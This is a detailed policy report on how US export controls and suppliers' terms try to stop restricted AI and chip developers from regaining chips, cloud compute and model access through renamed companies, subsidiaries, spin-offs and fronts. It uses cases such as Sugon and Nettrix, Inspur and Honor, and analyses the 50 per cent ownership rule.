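# Preventing sanctioned AI developers from regaining compute and model access through successor entities

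## The restrictions and why a new company can escape them

A restricted developer is an organisation that builds AI systems and that a government or private supplier has barred from obtaining certain chips, computing power or AI models. Most known cases involve Chinese developers and the United States, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. The restrictions usually apply to a company by name or location. But founding a company is cheap, and a restricted developer's people, money and technical work can continue in a new one, called a successor entity. Regulators and suppliers then have to work out whether the new customer is a continuation of the old developer.

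"Sanctioned" is an imprecise term here, because common usage covers both the financial sanctions imposed by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and the export controls imposed by BIS, and only the former are strictly sanctions. The word can also cover a developer restricted at home, such as one ordered by a national regulator to stop training large models for breaking safety rules. That developer would have the same motive to start again under a new name. However, almost all the documented cases come from export control, and their lessons may not fully apply to a domestic regulator, who can summon the founders and inspect the premises.

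### What the developer loses

The most serious loss for a sanctioned developer is access to chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors working in parallel for weeks or months, and they need the same kind of chip to run the finished models. Older or weaker chips can do this work too, but the developer needs more of them, more electricity and more time. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the agency's controls on the grounds that computing power on this scale can be used to train and run advanced models, which could support weapons development or cyber-espionage.

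A developer can also rent computing time from a cloud company, sending its work over a network to a data centre that may be on another continent. For training a model, this is almost as good as owning the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could lawfully rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the rankings of chip importers as data centres were built there to serve these companies. BIS has since taken the position that some of these arrangements were never lawful. A developer that can neither buy chips nor rent computing time has lost its main way around the restrictions on buying.

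The third thing a sanctioned developer can lose is access to other companies' models. Customers typically reach these through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. AI developers use rival models to write code and to test their own systems. They can also use them for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. This is probably the least serious of the three losses, because a developer cannot train at all without computing power, while rival models are a shortcut that can be partly replaced by models anyone may download.

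### Lists, headquarters and contracts

Restrictions come in three kinds: lists that name a party, controls that cover every company headquartered in certain countries, and private suppliers' terms of service. They differ in whether they cover goods, services or both, which matters to a developer trying to regain access.

BIS publishes the best-known list of names, the Entity List. An interagency committee adds a party by majority vote when it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Removing a party takes a unanimous vote. The party need not have broken any export rule. In March 2025, for instance, the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the committee judged to have developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. ABC News'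 *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported that the academy said the decision had no factual basis and asked for its withdrawal, and that China's Foreign Ministry called such listings an abuse.

Once a party is on the list, nobody may supply it with the items specified in its entry without a licence, which is BIS's permission for the transaction. The agency most commonly starts from a presumption that it will refuse. The requirement attaches to three kinds of movement:

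- An export, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, is chiefly a shipment or transmission out of the United States.
- A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export. Selling it on to a buyer in Malaysia is a re-export, and if that buyer passes it to another company in Malaysia, the handover is an in-country transfer. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, a US-origin item stays under the regulations however many times it changes hands. Foreign-made goods can also fall under them if they contain enough controlled American content or are produced using certain American technology.

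The Entity List imposes licence requirements only on items, meaning goods, software and technical information, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). A bank may wire money to a listed company if the payment has no connection to an unlawful transaction. A listing therefore does not by itself forbid a cloud company to rent computing time to the listed party, or a model company to open an API account for it, as long as no controlled item passes to that party. However, BIS treats any dealings with a listed party as a red flag, which obliges a supplier to inquire further before going ahead.

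OFAC's blocking list, formally the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, is much broader. US persons, wherever they are, may not engage in practically any transaction with a listed party and must freeze any of its property they hold. The list covers both goods and services, so an AI developer on it would lose its American API accounts along with its chips. The two lists serve different purposes, and a party on one is not automatically on the other.

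Controls based on headquarters apply to companies without naming them. Country Group D:5 consists of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, and the chip rules add Macau separately. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in any of these places, even if the chips are going to an office in, say, Europe. After exporters began to doubt whether the requirement was still in force for the most advanced chips, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it was. Licences can still be granted, and BIS's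 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for some advanced chips bound for China.

The headquarters control, too, is a control on goods. A November 2026 rule extended it indirectly to services by also requiring suppliers to get a licence for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent computing power to such companies on a large scale. The text of the rule does not cover computing time rented from an American facility, because chips installed inside the United States have never been exported. The control also does little about models. The same rule removed an earlier export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, and the government had never enforced that control.

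Restricting access, especially to models, therefore depends largely on terms of service, which are contracts. A model or cloud company may refuse customers from a given country or with a given kind of ownership, whether or not the law requires it. Its terms apply to whatever it sells, which in this field is mostly services, so they can be wider than the law. They are weaker than the law in that the usual penalty for breaking them is a closed account, and one supplier's terms do not bind another.

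### Why a listing does not follow the founders

Company law treats a company as a legal person, separate from the people who own it, run it and work for it. The company signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. This doctrine, called separate legal personality, exists for commercial reasons, such as protecting investors' personal assets if the company fails. It also means that when BIS lists a company, it lists only that legal person. If the same people found another company the next day, the new company is a different legal person and does not inherit the listing.

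Under BIS guidance, a listed company is still listed if it moves to another address or trades under a listed alias. Its branches and operating divisions are also covered, even under a different name, because they are legally part of the company. A separately incorporated subsidiary, parent or sister company is not covered unless BIS lists it as well. Employees of a listed university are subject to the requirements that apply to the university while they work there. An American company may hire a former employee of the university, but BIS regards a past job at any listed organisation as a red flag that calls for further inquiry first.

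As a result, the government has to list companies one at a time. BIS put Inspur Group, a large Chinese cloud computing and data company, on the Entity List in 2023 and added six of its subsidiaries in March 2025. In the two years between, the parent's listing did not by itself apply to them. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS conceded that it had frequently published extra rules to add such affiliates, and that listed parties could respond by creating more companies. Its remedy was a 50 per cent rule, which extends a listing to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. The government has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

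Being a separate legal entity is not a complete defence. BIS considers that a company is likely breaking the law if it acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed company to obtain what the listed company could not, whether or not the two are related by ownership. But this reasoning depends on the front buying for a listed party. If all the staff and work have moved to the new company, leaving nothing in the old one, it is much less clear that the new company is acting for anyone but itself, even though the reasons for restricting the developer still apply.

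### One developer, step by step

An invented case helps show where a successor might be caught. Marlstone develops large AI models and has its headquarters in a D:5 country.

*BIS lists Marlstone.* The company already needed a licence for advanced chips because of its location. Now its name is also on a list that suppliers around the world search, and several cloud and model companies close its accounts under their terms of service. Marlstone still uses its own name, so a supplier who searches for that name will find it.

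Two of Marlstone's former managers register a new company, Osier Data, in a country outside D:5. Some of the old investors put in money, and a group of engineers moves across. Osier is a new legal person and is on no list. The restrictions could still apply to Osier under an ownership test, if Marlstone holds enough of its shares. They could also apply under a headquarters test, if the managers run Osier from Marlstone's home city or if the chain of ownership leads back to a parent there. Both tests need facts that a company register may not supply. The register might show the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls Osier, or it might show a nominee, someone who appears on paper on another's behalf.

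*Osier passes a name check.* Name screening compares a customer's name with the official lists, which the US government merges into one Consolidated Screening List. A search for "Osier Data" correctly returns nothing, because the company is not listed. To learn more, the supplier needs a wider know-your-customer check, a procedure for establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do. BIS tells exporters to treat a near match in name or address as a red flag and to compare details such as corporate officers, business activities and contact information. Sharing premises with a listed company is also a red flag. In limited circumstances, such as when several listed parties share an address, BIS can list the address itself, and the licence requirement then applies to everyone there. A careful supplier would have reason to stop if Osier had taken over Marlstone's old office, but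 a new office and new directors remove those particular warnings.

Osier rents chips from a data centre in a third country. The chips are already in place, so nobody ships anything to Osier. The data centre's customer check could stop the deal if staff ask who owns Osier and get a truthful answer. The company that sold the chips to the data centre may also have to ask. Under the November 2026 rule, chip sellers are expected to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. In the rule's preamble, quoted by the National Law Review, BIS explained that it wanted to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", such as Osier's.

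*Osier opens an API account.* This is the smallest of the five transactions and perhaps the hardest to police, since an account may need little more than an email address and a means of payment. The model company's terms might exclude Osier because of who controls it, but someone has to discover who that is first. An identity check could confirm that the person opening the account is real, but it would not show whom she works for. If Osier buys through a reseller, which passes on access to its own customers, the model company may never deal with Osier at all. The new account then has to be linked to the old developer by other evidence, such as how the customer uses the model, and this requires the model company to have kept records of Marlstone's accounts from before it closed them.

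## When a new company counts as the old developer

Before a supplier can link Osier Data to Marlstone, it must decide which kinds of link matter. Osier has Marlstone's managers, some of its investors and a group of its engineers, but it is a separate legal entity. Other successors have the same owner but different staff, or the same staff and products but a different owner. If suppliers treat all of these companies as the old developer, they will turn away customers they are legally allowed to serve, but if they treat none of them that way, a developer can avoid a restriction by registering a new company.

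The table lists six types of new customer. Its last column shows how the Entity List applies to each in December 2026, while the 50 per cent rule is suspended.

| Type | What continues from the restricted developer | What is new | Does the listing follow automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed company | Everything: owners, managers, engineers, code, customers and usually premises | The name, and perhaps the address | Yes, because it is the same legal person |
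| Subsidiary | The owner, and often managers, engineers, code, customers and premises | A separate legal person | No, although it would under the 50 per cent rule if the subsidiary is foreign and at least half owned |
| Spin-off founded by former staff | Managers, engineers and their know-how; sometimes code, customers or premises | The legal person and, at least on paper, the owners | No |
| Sold business | Most of the managers, engineers, code and customers of one part of the developer | The owner | No |
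| Front company | The final user of the goods, and often nothing else | The buyer's name, owners, staff and premises | No, but supplying the listed party through the front still requires a licence |
| Independent customer | Nothing, or a few former employees | Everything else | No |

A company can change type. A subsidiary becomes a sold business on the day its parent sells it. A spin-off becomes a front if it starts buying on behalf of its founders' old employer, and a company register would not record that change.

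Renaming is legally the simplest case, because a listed party stays listed whatever it calls itself. BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in February 2015. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the university went on obtaining goods as Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were missing from its entry. Its suppliers still needed a licence, but an exporter who searched for the new name would have found nothing until June 2019, when BIS added the alias and the addresses.

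A front company is harder to find by comparing it with the restricted party, because the two may share no staff, code or premises. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came bundled in much larger contracts, through companies without credentials. Evidence of where the goods went exposes this kind of intermediary.

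The best-documented disputes concern subsidiaries, spin-offs and sold businesses. The companies made servers and phones, and AI models were not their main business, but the legal question is the same.

### Sugon and Nettrix

Sugon is a Chinese manufacturer of servers and supercomputers. BIS listed it on 24 June 2019, noting that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses of its machines. On the same day BIS listed Higon, which Sugon majority-owned, and two chip companies in which Higon held stakes. No rule at the time extended Sugon's listing to them. The committee that decides listings treated the chain of ownership as evidence that they posed a risk, and gave each its own entry.

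Nettrix appeared six months later, in December 2019. Asia Times reported in August 2024 that Qin Xiaoning, a Sugon vice president until just before the founding, led about 200 former Sugon employees in forming the company to keep access to American processors. Nettrix's vice president and chief technology officer had also spent more than a decade at Sugon. TechRepublic, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that Nettrix used Sugon's technology and customer base. By December 2022 Nettrix had more than a hundred supplier partners, including Intel and Nvidia, and in 2023 it became China's third-largest supplier of servers built around graphics processors, the chips most used for AI.

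There is no public evidence that the owner also stayed the same. Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it had business relations with Nettrix but no shareholding relationship. Nettrix had never disclosed its shareholders, so outsiders could not check this. Asia Times found that Qin and two senior Sugon executives were partners in an investment vehicle that held 12.86 per cent of Hygon, the chip designer that BIS listed in 2019. That gives the managers a shared financial interest, but it does not make Sugon the owner of Nettrix.

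Nettrix denied helping Sugon bypass the restrictions and said that its sales broke no rules. Its purchases may well have been lawful, since an unlisted company could buy many American chips without a licence. The New York Times also alleged that Nettrix had sold servers containing American chips to sanctioned organisations. Those sales could have required licences regardless of who founded the company.

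BIS listed Nettrix on 25 March 2025. By then, Nettrix had operated unlisted for about five years and three months, and Sugon had been listed for five years and nine months. BIS also listed two companies from the Suma group, which makes servers, on the same day. Sugon had sold its 30 per cent stake in Suma in July 2019, the month after its own listing, to a firm whose legal representative was Nie Hua, a senior Sugon executive. Suma stayed unlisted for about five years and eight months after the sale.

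Nettrix is the leading example of a successor reaching the Entity List, but on its face the listing is for conduct. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that Nettrix took part in developing China's exascale supercomputers, the fastest class of machine, and provided Sugon with significant manufacturing capabilities. It does not describe Nettrix as Sugon's successor, and its explanation does not mention the founders. The entry does contain one physical link between the companies, an address at 15 Haitai Huake Street in Tianjin that was already in Sugon's entry in 2019.

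The five-year delay is weak evidence that Nettrix was hard to identify. According to Asia Times, the executives' connections were easy to trace, and a 2021 Sugon brochure mentioned both Nettrix and Suma. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, blamed limited resources. BIS received $191 million a year. The agency may have known about the link well before it had the staff or the will to build a case.

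### Inspur's subsidiaries

After BIS listed Inspur Group on 2 March 2023, chip companies tried to work out whether they also had to stop supplying its subsidiaries, as Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units* (2025) recalled. The parent's listing alone did not oblige them to, even though the subsidiaries still had the same owner. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* calls this the "legally distinct" standard, and it applies again while the 50 per cent rule is suspended. TechRepublic reported that Intel and IBM resumed business with Inspur subsidiaries soon after the listing.

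One of the subsidiaries, Inspur Electronic Information, changed its registered address to a place about two kilometres from its parent within days of the listing, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips* (2026). A reporter who visited the new address in Jinan found an unmarked building. A guard said that few Inspur staff worked there and that the company was really based at the industrial park down the street. The move had no effect on the subsidiary's legal status, since it was unlisted before and after. Suppliers are supposed to inquire further when a customer shares premises with a listed company, so the move may have been intended to remove that warning sign.

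BIS listed six of the subsidiaries on 25 March 2025, two years and 23 days after it listed the parent. The entry for Inspur Electronic Information contains eight aliases and more than a dozen addresses, some of which are different translations of the same address. Inspur's Chinese name, Langchao, means "wave", and the entry gives number 1036 on Inspur Road, Wave Road and Langchao Road. BIS presumably included these variants so that a search would find the company whichever translation appeared on the paperwork.

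The listing omitted Inspur's American subsidiary, Aivres, which replaced the Inspur name on its Silicon Valley office after March 2023. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the New York Times that Aivres had the same servers, employees and offices as its parent. Trade records show that it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. It was still unlisted when the newspaper reported on it in September 2026, three and a half years after its parent's listing, and it was not among the companies BIS added that November. The 50 per cent rule would not change this, because it applies only to foreign companies (The National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026). Aivres did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

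A Chinese company called Maginfra is more difficult to classify. It dates from 2025, belongs to the government and has no direct link to Inspur on paper. The New York Times assembled several indirect ones:

- Maginfra's registered address is down the street from Inspur's headquarters.
- Many of its patents name inventors who have worked for Inspur.
- The legal representative of its parent company has held posts at firms affiliated with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners.
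- The two companies' websites are strikingly similar.

Each of these links could have an innocent explanation, since engineers change jobs and technology companies cluster together. Together they make it less likely that Maginfra is an independent customer, but they do not settle whether it is a spin-off, a front or a sister company under the same state owner. Maginfra and Inspur did not respond to requests for comment. In 2026 the US government granted a licence for Maginfra to receive Nvidia's H200 chips, which are less powerful than Nvidia's best. Either the licensing officials did not know of these links or they did not consider them a reason to refuse.

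### Honor and the real change of owner

In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its Honor phone business. Huawei was already on the Entity List, and it said its phone business could no longer get the components it needed (Huawei, 2020). It promised to hold no shares in the new Honor and take no part in managing it.

Fortune (2020) reported that the buyer was a consortium of more than 30 companies that supplied or distributed Honor phones, including firms backed by the city government of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters. *Huawei, HONOR, and China's Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a two-stage sale. Two state-backed investors set up the purchasing company on 27 September. On 17 November, the company's 98.6 per cent owner sold its shares to three investors, two of which had some private shareholders.

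Honor is the hard case because tests based on ownership and continuity would give different answers. Huawei kept no stake in Honor, so Honor would not count as Huawei under an ownership test. But the brand, products and suppliers were the same the day after the sale, and both sides said openly that the sale was meant to save the business from the restrictions. BIS has not listed Honor in the six years since.

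Treating Honor as separate from Huawei seems defensible, provided that Huawei really gave up control. A listing is meant to deny a particular party the benefit of American technology, and a seller that keeps no shares and no say in management no longer receives that benefit. Shenzhen's government was involved, which is a reason to look closely at who directs Honor, but a city government is a different owner from a company based in that city. The case for treating Suma as separate from its seller looks much weaker by the same standard, because a senior executive of the seller represented the buyer.

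If the restriction is meant to limit what a group of engineers can build, Huawei's sale of Honor did nothing to further that goal. Whether Honor counts as the old company therefore depends partly on why the government restricted Huawei, so comparing the two companies is not enough to decide.

### Legal tools that do not depend on ownership

BIS can restrict a successor without showing who owns it. The agency's main tools differ in what it must show and how much evidence it needs.

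The committee can list a new company if it has "reasonable cause to believe", a low standard of proof, that the company has been involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. It may also list anyone acting on such a company's behalf, and BIS may publish the listing without advance notice.

In November 2026 BIS listed seven companies, including Megaspeed, a cloud company; MSFusion, a Malaysian firm that had denied any equity link to Megaspeed a week earlier; and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quoted an analyst who objected that such listings rest on presumed risks rather than proven violations, which accurately describes the legal test. Alibaba denied that its subsidiary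 had ever diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

For a company that has only changed its name, BIS can add an alias to the existing entry. The voting rules make this harder than creating a new entry. The committee can create an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to modify one, and BIS classed the alias it added for the defence university as a modification.

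BIS can deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part, directly or indirectly, in transactions involving items under US export rules. Under 15 CFR 766.23 (*Related persons*, eCFR), BIS can use a **related-person order** to extend the denial to anyone tied to the company by ownership, control, a position of responsibility, affiliation or another business connection. The connection may arise after the original order, so the denial can be extended to a company founded later. BIS needs "reason to believe" that the connection exists and that extending the order would prevent evasion. The official who issues the order must then find that the extension is needed for that purpose.

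This wording fits a spin-off better than anything in the Entity List rules. A founder who was the old company's vice president held a position of responsibility there, and continued trade between the two companies is a business connection. But § 766.23 applies to denial orders and a few similar measures, not to Entity List entries, so BIS could not have used it to extend Sugon's listing to Nettrix. To use it against Nettrix, BIS would first have needed a denial order against Sugon. According to the eCFR, a temporary denial order requires BIS to show that a violation is imminent, which it can do with "sufficient reason to believe" that one is likely, and the order lasts at most 180 days before renewal.

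BIS can also add a company to an order by mistake. The company can get its name removed, but it may have no way to get the mistake acknowledged. In June 2023 BIS renewed a temporary denial order against Nordwind, a Russian airline, and added a Moscow company, Pegas Touristik, as a related person. According to BIS's *In the Matter of: OOO Pegas Touristik* (2023), Pegas complained five days later that it had received no notice. The next day BIS asked the company about its ownership, its structure and whether it was related to Nordwind at all. It removed Pegas on 27 June, 12 days after adding it. Pegas then appealed for a ruling that the original order had been void. It lost because an appeal can decide only whether the parties are related and whether the order is justified to prevent evasion, and by then no order named Pegas.

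BIS can require a licence for a particular export by sending the supplier an **"is informed" letter**. Several end-use provisions in part 744 of the export regulations allow this, and the usual test is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used in, or diverted to, a restricted activity or user. BIS judges this risk itself and does not have to prove a past violation. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from shipping A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before it published general rules.

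Letters to suppliers can restrict a successor faster than a listing can. Few companies make advanced chips, so a handful of letters naming the new company could cut off most of its direct supply while the committee is still considering a listing. But a letter binds only the supplier that receives it, and other sellers may never hear of it. It must also be based on a risk that the regulations already recognise, and sharing founders with a listed company is not in itself such a risk.

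BIS can bring a charge of evasion under section 764.2(h) of the export regulations, which prohibits any transaction or other action taken with intent to evade the rules. An administrative case can end in a fine or a denial order, and BIS must prove the charge on the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully.

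Intent is a serious obstacle in successor cases. Suppose a founder says she set up a company to keep buying American chips. If she bought them for her old employer, that statement is close to a confession. If the new company used them itself and nothing barred it from buying them, she can reply that she obeyed the rules as written. Prosecutors would also have to get her into an American courtroom, which is unlikely if she lives in China. Evasion charges are therefore more useful against fronts, and against intermediaries within reach of US courts, than against the founders of a spin-off.

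### Should continuity of people be enough?

None of these tools makes a company restricted simply because the old developer's people work there. Some would say that this is the gap to close. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Governments restrict a developer because of what it does, or is likely to do, with the technology.
2. What a developer can do depends mainly on its people and their know-how.
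3. If most of those people move together to a new company and carry on the same work, the new company is likely to do the same things.
4. Companies that pose the same risk should face the same restriction.
5. Therefore the restriction should pass to the new company on proof of continuity alone.

Premise 1 is close to the listing criteria, which concern activities and risks. Premise 2 is plausible for an AI developer because its code and models are easy to copy and its chips can be replaced if someone will supply them. It is less convincing for a manufacturer, which also needs factories.

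Premise 3 is the weak one, because what a company does with its skills depends on who directs it, who finances it and who buys from it. A team that once built military supercomputers might spend the next decade selling servers to banks. Reports that Nettrix sold to several of the same organisations as Sugon do support the premise, but they are evidence about customers. If the argument depends on that evidence, continuity of people is not sufficient by itself.

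Another objection to premise 4 is that people may lawfully leave an employer and start a company. The engineers at a listed developer are not on the list themselves, and usually nobody has accused them of anything. Sugon said it laid off hundreds of employees after its listing, and those people needed new jobs. A restriction that followed them to any new venture would penalise them for a past job, with no obvious end date. It could also be self-defeating, because governments presumably want talented people to leave restricted developers, and engineers have less reason to leave if the restriction comes with them.

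Defenders of the argument can reply that an export restriction only withholds certain foreign goods, to which the new company had no right, and leaves people free to work and found companies. They can add that the troubling cases go well beyond an individual's freedom to change jobs, as when a serving vice president leaves with about 200 colleagues six months after a listing to do similar work for similar customers.

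The reply shows that such a company need not be treated like any other newcomer. It does not show that continuity should suffice, because it relies on timing, scale and customers as well as on people. It does support a presumption. If senior managers and a large part of the technical team move together soon after a restriction, the regulator could treat the new company as covered unless it discloses its owners, customers and work and these show that it is independent. Under this rule, Nettrix would have had to name its shareholders, and Honor could have pointed to Huawei's exit. The drawback is that people would have to prove their independence even though nobody has shown that they did anything wrong, so they would need a prompt hearing with a wider scope than the one Pegas received.

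## Tests of ownership, control and headquarters

A regulator would have to weigh evidence and hold hearings to apply a presumption about teams that leave together, but a supplier with thousands of customers needs a quicker test. The existing tests are therefore cruder, and none takes account of who does the technical work. An ownership test is based on the combined shares that restricted parties hold in a customer. A control test is based on who can direct the customer, with or without shares. A headquarters test is based on the country where the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its head office.

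### Two 50 per cent rules

OFAC has the older ownership test. Under its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company counts as blocked if blocked persons directly or indirectly own 50 per cent or more of it, even if the company is not itself listed. The ban on dealing with listed parties then applies to it too. Since 2014, OFAC has added the stakes of several blocked persons together.

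BIS adopted OFAC's 50 percent threshold on 29 September 2025 in its Affiliates Rule. The rule extends an Entity List entry to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold at least half, directly or through other companies (Federal Register, 2025). It does the same for BIS's separate list of military end users and for some of the parties on OFAC's blocking list. BIS chose OFAC's figure because many exporters already checked for it, but invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

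When listed parties subject to different licensing terms jointly own a company, the rule applies the strictest of those terms to it. In BIS's example, one listed shareholder holds 35 per cent of a company. That shareholder needs a licence for every item under the export regulations, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. Another holds 15 per cent, needs a licence for a narrower range of items and gets case-by-case review. The company is subject to the first shareholder's terms, and would be even if the holdings were reversed. By the same logic, a strictly treated owner with 1 per cent would set the terms for a company in which a leniently treated owner held 49 per cent.

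The rule does not apply to American companies, even those that a listed party owns outright. These companies still need any licence that other export rules require for what they ship abroad.

The Affiliates Rule also extended each listing to the company's branches in every foreign country. Previously, if BIS listed a company under China, for example, the listing did not cover the company's own sales office in Malaysia unless BIS also listed that office or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. This gap has presumably reopened while the rule is suspended.

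An affiliate can ask for an exemption by arguing that it poses no significant risk of diverting goods to its owner. Granting the exemption requires a unanimous vote to modify the owner's entry.

### Working out the percentages

The word "indirectly" has a technical meaning here. According to OFAC, a blocked person indirectly owns the shares held by a company that is itself at least half owned by blocked persons. BIS's wording has the same effect, because it counts stakes held by unlisted companies that the rule already covers. A supplier can apply both rules in the same way:

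1. Start with a group consisting of the listed parties.
2. For each other company, add up the stakes that members of the group hold in it. If they come to 50 per cent or more, add the company to the group. (Under BIS's rule, only foreign companies become restricted in this way.)
3. Repeat until no further company qualifies.

The result can be very different from the listed parties' economic share, the fraction of a company's profits that would eventually reach them. To calculate that share, one multiplies the percentages along each chain of ownership and adds the products. In the table, L and M are listed parties and all the other companies are foreign and unlisted.

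| Shareholdings | Stake that counts | Economic share | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L owns 30% of X, and M owns 20% of X | 50% of X | 50% | Yes |
| L owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C | 50% of C | 25% | Yes, both B and C |
| The same chain, with C owning 50% of D | 50% of D | 12.5% | Yes, D as well |
| L owns 10% of C and 50% of B, and B owns 40% of C | 50% of C | 30% | Yes, both B and C |
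| L owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C | None of C | 49% | No |
| L owns 49% of X and appoints its whole board | 49% of X | 49% | No |

In the chain from L to C, B is part of the group because L owns half of it. B's entire 50 per cent stake in C therefore counts, even though L owns only half of B. Each further 50 per cent link halves L's economic share but does not affect coverage. After ten links, L would be entitled to less than a thousandth of the last company's profits, and that company would still be restricted.

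That makes sense given BIS's stated concern that goods will be passed to L, though it would look strange if the aim were to deprive L of income. An owner with half the shares at every link in the chain can usually at least block decisions there, and may be able to get a server sent wherever it likes. It is harder to defend leaving both B and C uncovered when L holds 49 per cent of B and B owns all of C, since L may well be B's largest shareholder.

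The rule would have covered only some of the companies that BIS dealt with one at a time. It would have covered Higon, which Sugon majority-owned, from the day BIS listed Sugon, and any foreign subsidiary in which the Inspur group held at least half. It would not have covered Suma, even before Sugon sold its 30 per cent stake, unless other listed parties held another 20 per cent. It would not have covered Nettrix either, if Sugon's claim to hold no shares in it was true. It would have stopped covering Honor on the day Huawei completed the sale.

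### Suspended for a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025 the United States and China agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the rule and China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China also agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. The US Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview on 30 October, and BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025.

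The two governments extended the truce in September 2026. On 9 November, the day before the Affiliates Rule would have returned, BIS published a rule extending its suspension until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the Affiliates Rule, which will return automatically unless the agency acts again.

The government suspended the rule as a concession to China, so the suspension is poor evidence that the rule was failing. BIS had said in September 2025 that the old standard did not adequately protect national security, and six weeks was too short to learn otherwise. As a side effect, listed companies have had 14 months' notice of the exact threshold and could have used the time to rearrange their shareholdings.

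### Does Red Flag 29 still apply?

Lawyers have disagreed about Red Flag 29 of the Affiliates Rule, which applies to a supplier that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner. The supplier must find out how much the listed party owns. If it cannot, it must assume the rule covers the customer, which usually means applying for a licence.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that this duty continues despite the suspension. Mondaq, by contrast, lists Red Flag 29 as part of the suspended rule.

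The doubt may go back to a drafting error. In its notice of the first suspension, BIS listed by number twelve instructions that would take effect in November 2026 and said that all the others took effect immediately. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) compared this list with the instructions in the Affiliates Rule. Instruction 2, which had created Red Flag 29, was not among the twelve, so the firm asked whether that part of the rule was still in effect.

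The suspension of the affiliates rule also covers Red Flag 29. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspends the rule's amendments to five parts of the export regulations, including part 732, where Red Flag 29 appears, and makes no exception for it. In the notice, BIS also says it is suspending "all changes" the rule had made.

The twelve numbers run up to 29, so they cannot refer to instructions in the Affiliates Rule, which has only 17. BIS describes them as instructions in the suspension notice's own regulatory text, but the published notice contains no such instructions, so the numbers are probably left over from an earlier draft.

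The codified regulations show that Red Flag 29 was suspended for the first year, since a note under the list of red flags in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* states that paragraph 29 "was stayed" until 9 November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's own summary, the extension also covers part 732, and this undercuts the firm's conclusion. Red Flag 29 is therefore not in force in December 2026, and it will return with the rest of the rule.

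This matters less in practice because BIS's published red flags are only examples, and a supplier must still look into any suspicious circumstance it comes across. If it learns that a listed developer owns part of a customer, it should ask whether the goods are for that developer. But for now, it does not have to establish what percentage the developer owns, or apply for a licence just because it cannot.

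### Control without half the shares

Control is the power to decide what a company does. Owning most of the voting shares usually gives a shareholder control, but there are other ways to get it. A minority shareholder may have the right to appoint the directors. A lender may be able to veto the budget. A company that licenses essential code to a start-up may be able to close it by withdrawing the license. Sometimes the managers follow a former boss's instructions.

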